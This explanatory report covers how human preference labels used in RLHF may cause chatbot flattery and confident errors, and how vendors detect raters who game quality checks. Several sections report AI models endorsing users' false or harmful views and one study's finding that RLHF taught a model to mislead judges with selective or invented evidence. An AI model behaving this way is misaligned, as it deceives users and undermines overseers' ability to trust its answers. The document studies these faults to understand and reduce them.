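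In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question with a stricter definition, counting agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. They also compared HH-RLHF with two other datasets, including Chatbot Arena, where members of the public put their own questions to two models and vote on the answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

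| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, the public leaned towards agreement almost as much as the crowdworkers did, and far more than they did on moral and personal questions where the user was wrong. Arena voters aren't paid by the task and nobody scores them, so sincere preference explains their votes better than gaming does.

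The crowdworkers' lean also shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9 points as the stakes of the user's claim rose. Someone who clicked without reading wouldn't have noticed the stakes. But the three groups saw different questions and answers, and an AI model did the grading, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pay. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these labels.

A second new result suggests that much of the flattery is present before preference training begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) took three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, and gave every copy three tests of sycophancy. By the end of fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, each model had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four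 of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase late in training, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came when one of the models, OLMo 3, was trained on automatically checked rewards.

This doesn't clear paid raters completely. A sizable share of the example answers came from more advanced models that had already been through preference training, so raters' tastes could have reached the small models through them. For Tülu 3, one of the three, GPT-4o wrote some of the example answers and also supplied preference ratings. Yang and colleagues therefore show only that the preference stage added little flattery to these models, not that raters had little to do with it. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning started, though some kinds increased during it.

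### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

OpenAI blamed its best-known flattery problem more on users' ratings than on paid raters. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users excessively and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If that signal drew on paid raters' labels, as InstructGPT's did, then their labels may have been limiting the sycophancy.

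OpenAI's tests hadn't caught the problem. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and its post doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the new reward.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user could make flattery worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect in 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by seven percentage points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. Only the text before the question changed, so a developer would not find the cause of that increase in a bad batch of labels.

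Honest preferences, example answers, user ratings and personalisation can all contribute to flattery. Gaming may also contribute, but there is more direct evidence for each of the other causes. Optimisation could then have amplified any bias towards flattery in the labels, as in the analysis by Shapira and colleagues.

### Confident error

Raters can reward a confident mistake because they didn't check it or because they couldn't. Sharma and colleagues tested the second possibility with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained why the misconception was wrong and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They had no internet access, and the misconception belonged to an imaginary user, so their own pride was not at stake. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

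The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed the same weakness. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had generated 4,096 versions of each false answer and kept the most convincing. Still, the result suggests that careful people without the relevant knowledge can pass on errors that look like carelessness.

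Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people more likely to miss a model's mistakes. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and hired people to judge answers from before and after training. Those judging the reading questions had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

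In one version of the reading task, RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but judges approved its answers six percentage points more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41% of its answers before and 65% after. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than random guessing. According to the researchers, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

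The rushed judges in this study only tested the finished models, although people often cite it as a warning about rushed raters. The rewards were based on labels from people who had worked without a time limit or from Chatbot Arena users, except in the programming task, where the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. If the result is sound, it shows that RLHF can make errors more persuasive without anyone gaming the training labels.

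The 2024 evidence that training on human approval teaches language models to mislead people may not be sound. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that such training creates an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 figures are now a poor guide to the size of the effect.

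Raters' lack of knowledge is the best-supported explanation for confident errors. In practice it is hard to separate from gaming, because a deadline can stop a rater from finding out what she doesn't know. A rater with three minutes and a search engine may do no better than one with an hour and no search engine. An assertive tone could mislead both, since it made crowdworkers miss errors in Hosking and colleagues' study. An experiment would have to vary the deadline and access to sources independently to separate the two causes.

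### When raters have no settled opinion

Some labels may reflect neither gaming nor preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical rater in the PRISM dataset scored more than half of her pairs of similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

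Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient about harm, which helps explain why filtering them out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on everyone's ratings might therefore be more permissive than a model trained only on consistent raters' ratings, and someone examining the more permissive model later could mistake the difference for a sign of carelessness.

But the consistent raters weren't necessarily the better judges. The researchers measured consistency by comparing how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts. A rater who gives every privacy question a 90 will look more consistent than one who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones, although the second may be reading more closely. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting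 raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

Demographic and psychological traits also explained little of the inconsistency, so a vendor couldn't avoid it by hiring different kinds of people. Higher pay or a looser deadline might get a rater to read a greeting more carefully, but wouldn't give her an opinion about it if she had none.

### Auditing the rater's condition

Another possible cause is stressful working conditions, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests could shift many raters' labels together. The paper predicts that stressed raters come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support, which would make the trained model especially validating towards people in distress.

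The proposed audit looks for this pattern in finished models. An auditor would give each model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to each. Software would then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much of the answer is validation before it suggests help. A model that was equally warm on every topic would count against the hypothesis.

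The version of 30 September 2026 contains a plan for a pilot study but no results. The pilot would test whether the measurements work, using three successive copies of Tülu 3, but could not show that stressed raters caused anything. To show that, researchers would need records of what raters had seen and how their choices changed, or an experiment that varied their working conditions. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and little comes from those who compare chatbot answers.

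### How much training still depends on paid raters?

AI judges had begun replacing some raters by 2023, when Claude 2 was released. Its reward model was trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and an AI's judgements of harmlessness. Automatic checks of code and mathematics have also reduced the share of training that needs a person to compare two answers, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that preference data remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

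Mercor and OpenAI's projects still rely on thousands of paid workers. But a headcount doesn't measure what share of a model's behaviour depends on paid raters, because one expert's rubric may influence a model more than a thousand preference labels.

AI judges don't necessarily remove the raters' influence, because the judges may have learned from people's preferences. *Rater State Bias* points out that a bias could then pass from one model to the next with no rater involved, which would make its origin harder to find.

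### How rubrics and reference answers carry the problem

A rubric gives one person's decision a long reach. In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge scores each one. The method then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change their advantages. A stock line such as "the answer is clear and well organised" therefore does little harm when all the answers are clear. A criterion such as "the answer supports the user's view" can do much more damage, because only some answers will meet it.

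Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested rubrics of the second kind. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to encourage flattery, and had Claude Opus write one rubric promoting each value and another promoting its opposite. Although they never mentioned flattery to Claude, the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

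The researchers then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on the rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10. Values picked at random gave mixed results.

The experiment shows that a well-meant criterion can train a model to flatter even when no label is careless. An AI wrote these rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how often people write bad ones. A rater with a flat fee and a strict reviewer might choose criteria like these because nobody is likely to object to them.

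A wrong reference answer can mislead an automatic check in a similar way. Suppose a rater supplies a wrong answer to a maths problem, and the model gives the same wrong answer in four of 16 attempts. Those four score 1 and the other 12 score 0, including any that are correct. The four matching attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the rest about −0.6, so training makes the wrong answer more common. If no attempt had matched the wrong reference, all 16 would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

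A wrong reference is therefore most harmful when the model already tends to make the same mistake. That is more likely if the rater copied the answer from a chatbot, since a mistake made by one language model is often one that another could make. A mistake the rater made herself might be so unusual that the model never reproduces it.

### The comparison that would connect gaming to a fault

To trace a fault such as flattery to gaming, a developer would need to train three versions of the same model. The first would use all the labels, and the second would leave out those from raters the developer knows to have gamed their metrics. Because removing labels also leaves less data, the third would leave out an equal number of other raters' labels, matched by topic and difficulty. If flattery fell only in the second version, the gamed labels would have been part of the cause.

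None of the experiments described above makes this comparison. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preferences without knowing which raters had gamed anything, as did Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Yang and colleagues compared stages of training, and Wu created the errors artificially. Developers and vendors are better placed to make the comparison, because they hold the training data and the records of which raters they removed and why. Those records would still omit raters who were never caught, so a small difference between the models could mean either that gaming did little harm or that most of the gamed ratings were still in the data.

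## Which defences work, and how are they gamed in turn?

A developer can leave gamed labels out of training only if it can work out who produced them. Most checks compare a rater's answer with a known answer, her own earlier answer or a chatbot's answer. A rater who takes a shortcut will pass the check if the shortcut gives the expected result, and some careful raters will fail it.

### Gold questions

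Gold questions are tasks to which the vendor already knows the answer, mixed in among ordinary ones. Suppose a vendor hides five of them in a batch and requires at least four right answers. A rater who gets 90% of tasks right has a 92% chance of passing. The chance is still 53% for a rater who gets 70% right, and 19% for someone clicking at random on two-way comparisons. A vendor that dismissed everyone who failed would therefore lose about one in 12 of the more accurate raters and keep more than half of the less accurate ones.

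A longer test works much better. With 50 gold questions and a pass mark of 40, the better rater passes 99% of the time and the worse one 8%. But the vendor has to find 50 comparisons with a clear winner and pay for labels it already knows. Mistakes in the answer key also hurt good raters. If one gold answer in ten is wrong, the better rater matches the key only 82% of the time, and her chance of passing the five-question test falls from 92% to 78%.

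*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a reward model to find clear comparisons. They rank comparisons by the model's confidence and take the top ones, and they suggest that experts then remove any doubtful ones. On most of the six public preference datasets they tried, the model agreed with the recorded choice on more than 90% of the comparisons in the top tenth by confidence.

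The drawback is that clear comparisons are usually easy, so a rater who skims may get them right. The reward model could also be most confident where the better answer is longer, if it learned from raters who favoured length. A vendor could choose gold questions so that the longer answer is right in only half of them, and a rater who went by length alone would then do no better than chance. She might still pass by using another cue, such as a confident tone.

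Liu and colleagues tested their gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person picked the safer of two answers to each of nine prompts, most of which asked for help with something harmful or illegal. Two of the nine were gold questions, which looked like the other prompts for half the participants and included a line telling the other half which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold questions right.

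With the disguised questions, people who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven comparisons, and people who missed at least one scored 81.1%. With the instructed version, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions separated good raters from poor ones by 11 points instead of seven, but each half had only 45 people, so the difference could well be chance. In one example from the instructed version, the answer that earned the bonus gave advice on using social media to hurt a former partner, while the other advised against it. Someone who read both answers but missed the added line would have failed by choosing the safer one.

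Because every participant could earn the bonus, the experiment doesn't show whether it made anyone work harder. Liu and colleagues do give a mathematical reason to expect less from such bonuses than ordinary statistics would suggest. If a rater's effort never changed, adding gold questions would quickly make the pass-or-fail result reliable, with the remaining uncertainty shrinking exponentially. But a rater who expects to pass comfortably can relax a little. The more gold questions there are, the closer to the pass mark she can safely aim. In their model, the uncertainty then shrinks only in proportion to

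1 / √(n log n)

where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 100 to 400 cuts it by a little more than half.

Paying raters a bonus in proportion to their measured quality removes the pass mark. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this bonus and a pass-or-fail one, and compares both with an ideal in which the developer can see exactly how carefully each rater works. With the proportional bonus, the developer's shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so going from 100 checks to 400 cuts it to about a quarter. With the pass-or-fail bonus, it shrinks more slowly. However, a rater on the proportional bonus loses a little pay for every gold question she misses, including those where the answer key is wrong.

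### Workers who pool what they know

Gold questions work only while raters can't recognise them, and a group of raters can often identify them by comparing the questions they were shown. Suppose 1,000 workers each see ten gold questions from a pool of 50, while each ordinary item goes to three workers. Each gold question is then seen by 200 workers on average, so anyone who can count how often items appear across the group can pick out the gold questions.

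In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), Checco, Bates and Demartini built a system that signals which questions are most likely to be gold. Workers install a browser plug-in, which shares information through an external server. The attack exploits the limited size of the gold set, and shuffling the questions doesn't stop it. The same researchers had already concluded in *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2019) that the most common countermeasures were ineffective in practical conditions.

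In the experiment, workers with this plug-in spent more time on the signalled questions but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work went up. But people under a tight time target would have more reason to answer the signalled questions carefully and click through the rest.

A vendor can use each gold question only a few times, so that raters can't identify it by counting how often it appears. The vendor then needs far more gold questions, and for expert tasks each one might take hours to write and check. It could instead choose ordinary items after raters have answered them and have an expert check those, so that raters can't recognise in advance which items will be checked.

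### Showing raters the answers

Some projects stop hiding gold questions and use them to teach workers. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). Amazon, which owns Mechanical Turk, employed most of the researchers. Workers drew boxes around the faces in photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces. After a gold photograph, the software showed workers the correct boxes beside their own and how many faces they had missed.

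The researchers scored the work by how closely workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero. The average was 73.7% without feedback and 75.5% with one gold photograph for every four ordinary ones. A more elaborate version reached 79.3%. It put most of the gold photographs early, showed workers their current score and quality tier, paid bonuses for accuracy, and blocked workers who failed three gold photographs in a row and had a low overall score.

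Quality declined as people worked through more photographs, unless they received regular feedback, in which case it held steady. But many workers who received feedback left after a few photographs, so part of the gain may have come from losing weaker workers rather than teaching them. The elaborate version also changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the bonuses or the blocking contributed.

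Once a worker sees the feedback, she knows the photograph was gold and can warn others. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the plug-in attack. But visible gold is fairer to workers than a hidden test, because they find out what they did wrong and can object if the answer key is mistaken.

The method is riskier for preference labels than for labels with a right answer, such as whether a face is inside a box. Feedback on whether a chatbot should sound warm or neutral teaches raters what the developer likes, which defeats the purpose if the developer wants to learn what other people prefer.

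### Asking the same question twice

A vendor can also check raters without knowing any right answers, by repeating comparisons and seeing whether each rater makes the same choice again. Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend this for preference labels because careful people can legitimately disagree with an expert, so comparing a rater with an expert is an inefficient way to measure the rater's effort.

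Suppose a vendor repeats 40 comparisons. A careful rater who makes the same choice 90% of the time will match her earlier answers on about 36 of them. Someone who clicks at random will match on about 20, and someone who reads half the comparisons and guesses the rest will match on about 24. The vendor can tell these raters apart fairly well.

But a rater who always chooses the longer answer will match on all 40 and appear to be the best on the project. So will one who always asks the same chatbot, if it gives the same reply each time. The researchers' model can't reveal this problem because it assumes that careless raters choose at random. Swapping the order of the answers wouldn't expose either rater, because their choices don't depend on position.

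Repeated questions can also penalise raters who are honestly unsure. In the small memory study described earlier, people made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days, although they weren't paid to hurry. A vendor that required 80% consistency could dismiss people who had no settled preference between two similar answers. Repeating comparisons on which most raters have a clear view would work better, but raters are also most likely to remember their earlier choices on those.

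### Credit for what a chatbot can't supply

Raters who secretly consult the same chatbot will agree with one another, so an ordinary agreement score rewards them. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted peer prediction to deal with this. The developer has a chatbot label the same comparisons and sorts them by the chatbot's choice. Among the comparisons where the chatbot made the same choice, the score for a two-way question is

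score = (how often the rater matches a colleague on the same comparison) − (how often her choice on one comparison matches the colleague's choice on another)

The developer then averages the results across chatbot choices, giving more weight to the more common ones. When there are more than two possible labels, the method counts two labels as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict.

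An example shows why copying earns nothing. Suppose that answer A is better in 70% of the comparisons where the chatbot chose A. Two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of these comparisons. Each chooses A 62% of the time, so their choices on unrelated comparisons will match 53% of the time. Each scores the difference, about 15 points. A rater who copies the chatbot always chooses A, so she matches a careful colleague 62% of the time whether they judge the same comparison or different ones, and she scores zero. If her colleague copies too, they match 100% of the time in both cases, and she still scores zero.

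A cheat's chatbot won't always give the same answers as the developer's. The method needs two strong assumptions to guarantee that raters gain nothing from any form of cheating. Given the developer's chatbot labels, the cheats' chatbot labels must add almost no information about the right answer or about one another. Neither assumption generally held when the researchers tested five language models. Even separate answers from the same model were still related after the researchers accounted for a third answer from that model.

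A weaker assumption is enough against simpler cheating, in which a rater does some tasks honestly and copies or guesses the rest. Careful raters' answers must have more in common with each other, beyond what the developer's chatbot labels explain, than chatbot users' answers have with each other or with careful raters' answers. The assumption generally held when the developer and the cheating raters used the same model, but not always when they used different ones. A rater could therefore try to escape detection by choosing a less common chatbot. She could also read the comparison and combine her own view with the chatbot's, which the weaker guarantee doesn't cover.

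The researchers tested the score on a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. They replaced some of the raters with three kinds of simulated cheats, each making up at most a fifth of the raters: those who always used GPT-4, those who clicked at random, and those who nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often each method ranked an original rater above a simulated cheat, which random ranking would do 50% of the time.

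| Method | Average | Level exceeded in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Counting matches with other raters | 65% | 40% |
| Standard statistical model of each rater's errors | 68% | 41% |
| Peer prediction without chatbot labels | 70% | 43% |
| Counting only matches that differ from the chatbot | 70% | 45% |
| Peer prediction with chatbot labels | 85% | 77% |

The advantage was smaller on labels for offensive comments. For hatefulness, the new score averaged 85% and ordinary peer prediction 84%. Chatbot labels for half of the tasks were usually enough for the new score to beat ordinary peer prediction.

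These results probably overstate how well the method works in one way, because the simulated cheats used a chatbot for everything and so were easier to spot than someone who uses one occasionally. They probably also understate it in another way, since some of the original raters may have been cheating and the test counted them as honest. All the models are now old. If a newer chatbot agrees with careful raters on nearly every comparison, raters will have little left to earn credit on.

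A score of 85% isn't good enough to dismiss people automatically. Some original raters scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had received unusually difficult comparisons. The score also doesn't protect against shortcuts that have nothing to do with chatbots. If two raters always choose the longer answer, and length is unrelated to the chatbot's choice, they will match on every comparison but on only half of unrelated pairs, which earns them 50 points. Zhang and colleagues built the method to discount any low-effort clue that the developer can observe, so a developer could in principle include length as well, but it would have to think of each shortcut first.

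### Making chatbots harder to use

Preventing raters from using chatbots would make detection less important. In the Prolific experiment, researchers asked 720 workers to summarise a medical abstract, and combined three sets of instructions with three ways of presenting the text, some of which made it harder to copy. The instructions made no mention of chatbots, asked for a summary "in your own words", or told workers not to use ChatGPT and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or with copying and pasting disabled. The table shows the classifier's estimates of the share of summaries that came from a chatbot.

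| Instruction | Ordinary text | Text as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use ChatGPT | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The best combinations cut chatbot use by a little over 40%, while a polite hint on its own had no measurable effect. Each group had only about 80 people, so differences of a few points between groups mean little. But workers also admitted to less chatbot use overall, and the stricter test based on speed and stray text showed a decline too.

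Directly asking workers not to use ChatGPT reduced the share of key terms by 6.2% among summaries that the classifier labelled as human. The workers may have written less thorough summaries without help. Alternatively, the request may have removed some chatbot summaries that the classifier had wrongly labelled as human, which would also lower the average.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* also points out that barriers remove evidence of LLM use. If nobody can paste, researchers can no longer use pasting as a clue, and people who have broken an explicit rule may be less willing to admit it. By the time the paper appeared, chatbots could read images, and some tools let people send text to a chatbot by selecting it. Showing text as an image also makes the work harder for people who depend on a screen reader or translation software. Blocking paste achieves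 even less for preference labels, because the rater only has to enter the chatbot's choice.

### Catching chatbot users without dismissing honest ones

Cox obtained leaked instructions that bar reviewers on OpenAI projects from using GPTZero and similar detectors because "They are not reliable". Reviewers also can't use Grammarly or AI translation when writing feedback. The ban on detectors makes sense, since GPTZero performed poorly in the 2023 Mechanical Turk study. But the instructions don't establish that people are better at detecting AI text, and Cox doesn't report any test of the reviewers' accuracy.

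Even fairly accurate reviewers can accuse many honest people when most raters are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use chatbots, and reviewers catch 60 of them but wrongly accuse 5% of the other 900. Of the 105 accusations, 45 (43%) would be false.

A second reviewer would help if their mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's. Requiring both to agree would then flag about 36 chatbot users and only two honest raters. But both reviewers look for the same signs, so an honest rater who writes quickly and often uses dashes could easily look suspicious to both.

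The rule against telling raters what aroused suspicion may do little to prevent evasion, since people like Alice, the worker who spoke to *New Scientist*, already guess many of the clues. It harms honest raters more, because they don't know what to avoid next time. One of Cox's contractors called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor told Cox that it removes people once it has confirmed AI use, but didn't say what counts as confirmation.

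A vendor could reduce the harm by giving a suspected rater a short live task, or asking her to talk through a recent decision, before removing her. This would let an honest rater show that she can do the work, though it would take more of a reviewer's time and could embarrass her if she is nervous.

### Better pay or clearer instructions?

Besides catching poor work after the fact, the vendor could try to get better work by paying more, but this depends on what the extra pay rewards. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that higher piece rates led online workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, Mason and Watts suspected an anchoring effect, in which workers judged what was fair by the rate they were offered.

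Later studies cited by Hettiachchi and colleagues did find that money improved quality on tasks where more time or effort leads to a better result. Comparing two long answers is such a task, since a rater who spends longer can check more facts. One of the studies found that pay improved the work of moderately engaged workers but had little effect on the very engaged or very disengaged. But a higher rate per comparison also makes skimming more profitable, unless the vendor ties the extra money to quality.

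The way a vendor pays can make the work worse. In the face-labelling experiment, workers normally received one fixed price for photographs with up to seven faces and a higher one for those with more. Paying four cents per face instead lowered the score from 73.7% to 69.1%. Another group was offered the same total, but as four cents for the photograph and a bonus afterwards for each face labelled correctly. That group scored 59.5%. The researchers think workers were reluctant to do extra work without guaranteed pay.

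*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) describes an experiment in which clearer instructions helped much more than a bonus. The researchers paid 307 people on Prolific to look at 100 photographs of building entrances and decide whether a wheelchair user could get in. One group received only a general standard, that the entrance must be accessible without another person's help. A second group received partial rules, and a third specific ones. For example, a doorstep of up to two centimetres was acceptable, and a ramp had to have a handrail.

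Accuracy was 74.9% with the general standard, 76.8% with partial rules and 85.6% with full rules. Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50. Across all the instructions, the bonus raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%. Its effect was statistically significant only for people with full rules, who reached 86.7%.

The benefit of rules is partly built into the experiment, because one of the researchers labelled the photographs by the same rules. Someone given only the general standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, and the researchers would mark her wrong. The full rules therefore helped people judge, but also told them how the answer key worked. The improvement is real for a client that wants those rules applied, but it would mislead one that wanted to know which entrances wheelchair users could actually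 get through.

The bonus may have had little effect because it rewarded accuracy only loosely. Participants received it if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. Someone who is right 75% of the time would earn it 53% of the time, and someone who is right 85% of the time would earn it 82% of the time. Improving from 75% to 85% was therefore worth about 88 pence on average, in return for extra care over all 100 photographs. However, because the ten answers were chosen at random, participants could not save their effort for the ones that counted.

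Both improvements required more time. People with full rules spent 2.95 seconds on each photograph, compared with 2.56 seconds for those with the general standard. If a vendor paid the same rate per photograph, the full rules would reduce hourly earnings by 13%. People who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer than those who couldn't. Even so, participants seemed to like the rules. With full rules, 56% said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43% for the general standard, and they had trouble with fewer photographs.

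Rules for comparing chatbot answers would be harder to write. A rule such as "prefer the answer that cites a source" is easy to apply and easy to game, since a rater can look for a citation without opening the source. If the rule is poor, every rater who follows it will make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the labels look reliable.

### Random audits

An expert can audit a random sample of a rater's submitted work. The rater can't prepare by recognising a gold question or learning which days the expert works. In a 2026 position paper, Kim and colleagues argue that developers should plan audits as a security game, in which an inspector with limited resources chooses a policy and an opponent who knows something about it decides where to cheat. Airports and the US Coast Guard have used the same mathematics to schedule patrols. Kim and colleagues propose audits of feedback data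 but don't test them.

The argument for random audits is that raters learn which work gets checked. If a vendor always checks the first 50 labels or the fastest raters, a rater can work carefully on the first 50 and then make her recorded pace look slower. Kim and colleagues suggest concentrating audits on the labels that would influence the model most and on raters with unusual records, while keeping enough randomness that no rater can be sure of avoiding an audit. An honest rater with uncommon views would then face more audits than her colleagues.

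Suppose an expert audits 2% of labels, and a skimmed label fails the audit 30% of the time. A rater who skims 40 comparisons in an hour has a 21% chance of failing at least one audit. If a single failure meant removal, that risk would easily deter the earlier rater when she had 100 hours of work left, because a 3% risk was enough then. It wouldn't deter her with ten hours left, when the risk had to be 30%.

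But careful raters fail audits too. If 10% of a careful rater's labels would fail an audit and she completes ten comparisons an hour, her chance of failing at least one audit is 2% in any one hour and 86% over 100 hours. A vendor that removed people after one failure would eventually lose most of its careful raters. Vendors therefore have to wait until a rater fails clearly more often than honest mistakes would explain, and a short project may not last long enough for that.

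### Asking users instead

Developers can avoid many of these problems by collecting ratings from unpaid users. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to their question and lets them choose the one they prefer. These users know what they wanted to find out, and they have no hourly target. But they may click on either answer just to continue, and the developer can't easily test them with gold questions or repeats, because they decide what to ask.

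Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often than a careless one. They express this as

P(chooses the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (always clicks at random) to 1 (always pays attention). If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, and the developer discards the labels of the least attentive users.

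Cai and Li tested filtering out the least attentive users in a simulation of 400 users, each with 50 comparisons. They trained one language model on everyone's labels and another on the labels of the most attentive 80%. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points. It made no difference when the two answers in each comparison came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then looked alike.

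The simulation used a reward model to make attentive choices and a coin flip to make careless ones, but real users may be careless in other ways. If the stronger model usually writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look very attentive. A user who has good reason to prefer the weaker model's shorter answers will look careless, and the developer will discard her opinion.

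Unpaid users have biases too. Chatbot Arena votes, for example, show a preference for answers that agree with the user. Removing pay takes away one reason to game the ratings, but it shifts work from paid raters to people who do it for nothing. Cai and Li suggest that developers could encourage careful feedback by giving attentive users credits or badges. Users would then have a new reason to game the ratings, and anyone who worked out how the developer measured attentiveness could raise their score by guessing which answer came from the stronger model.
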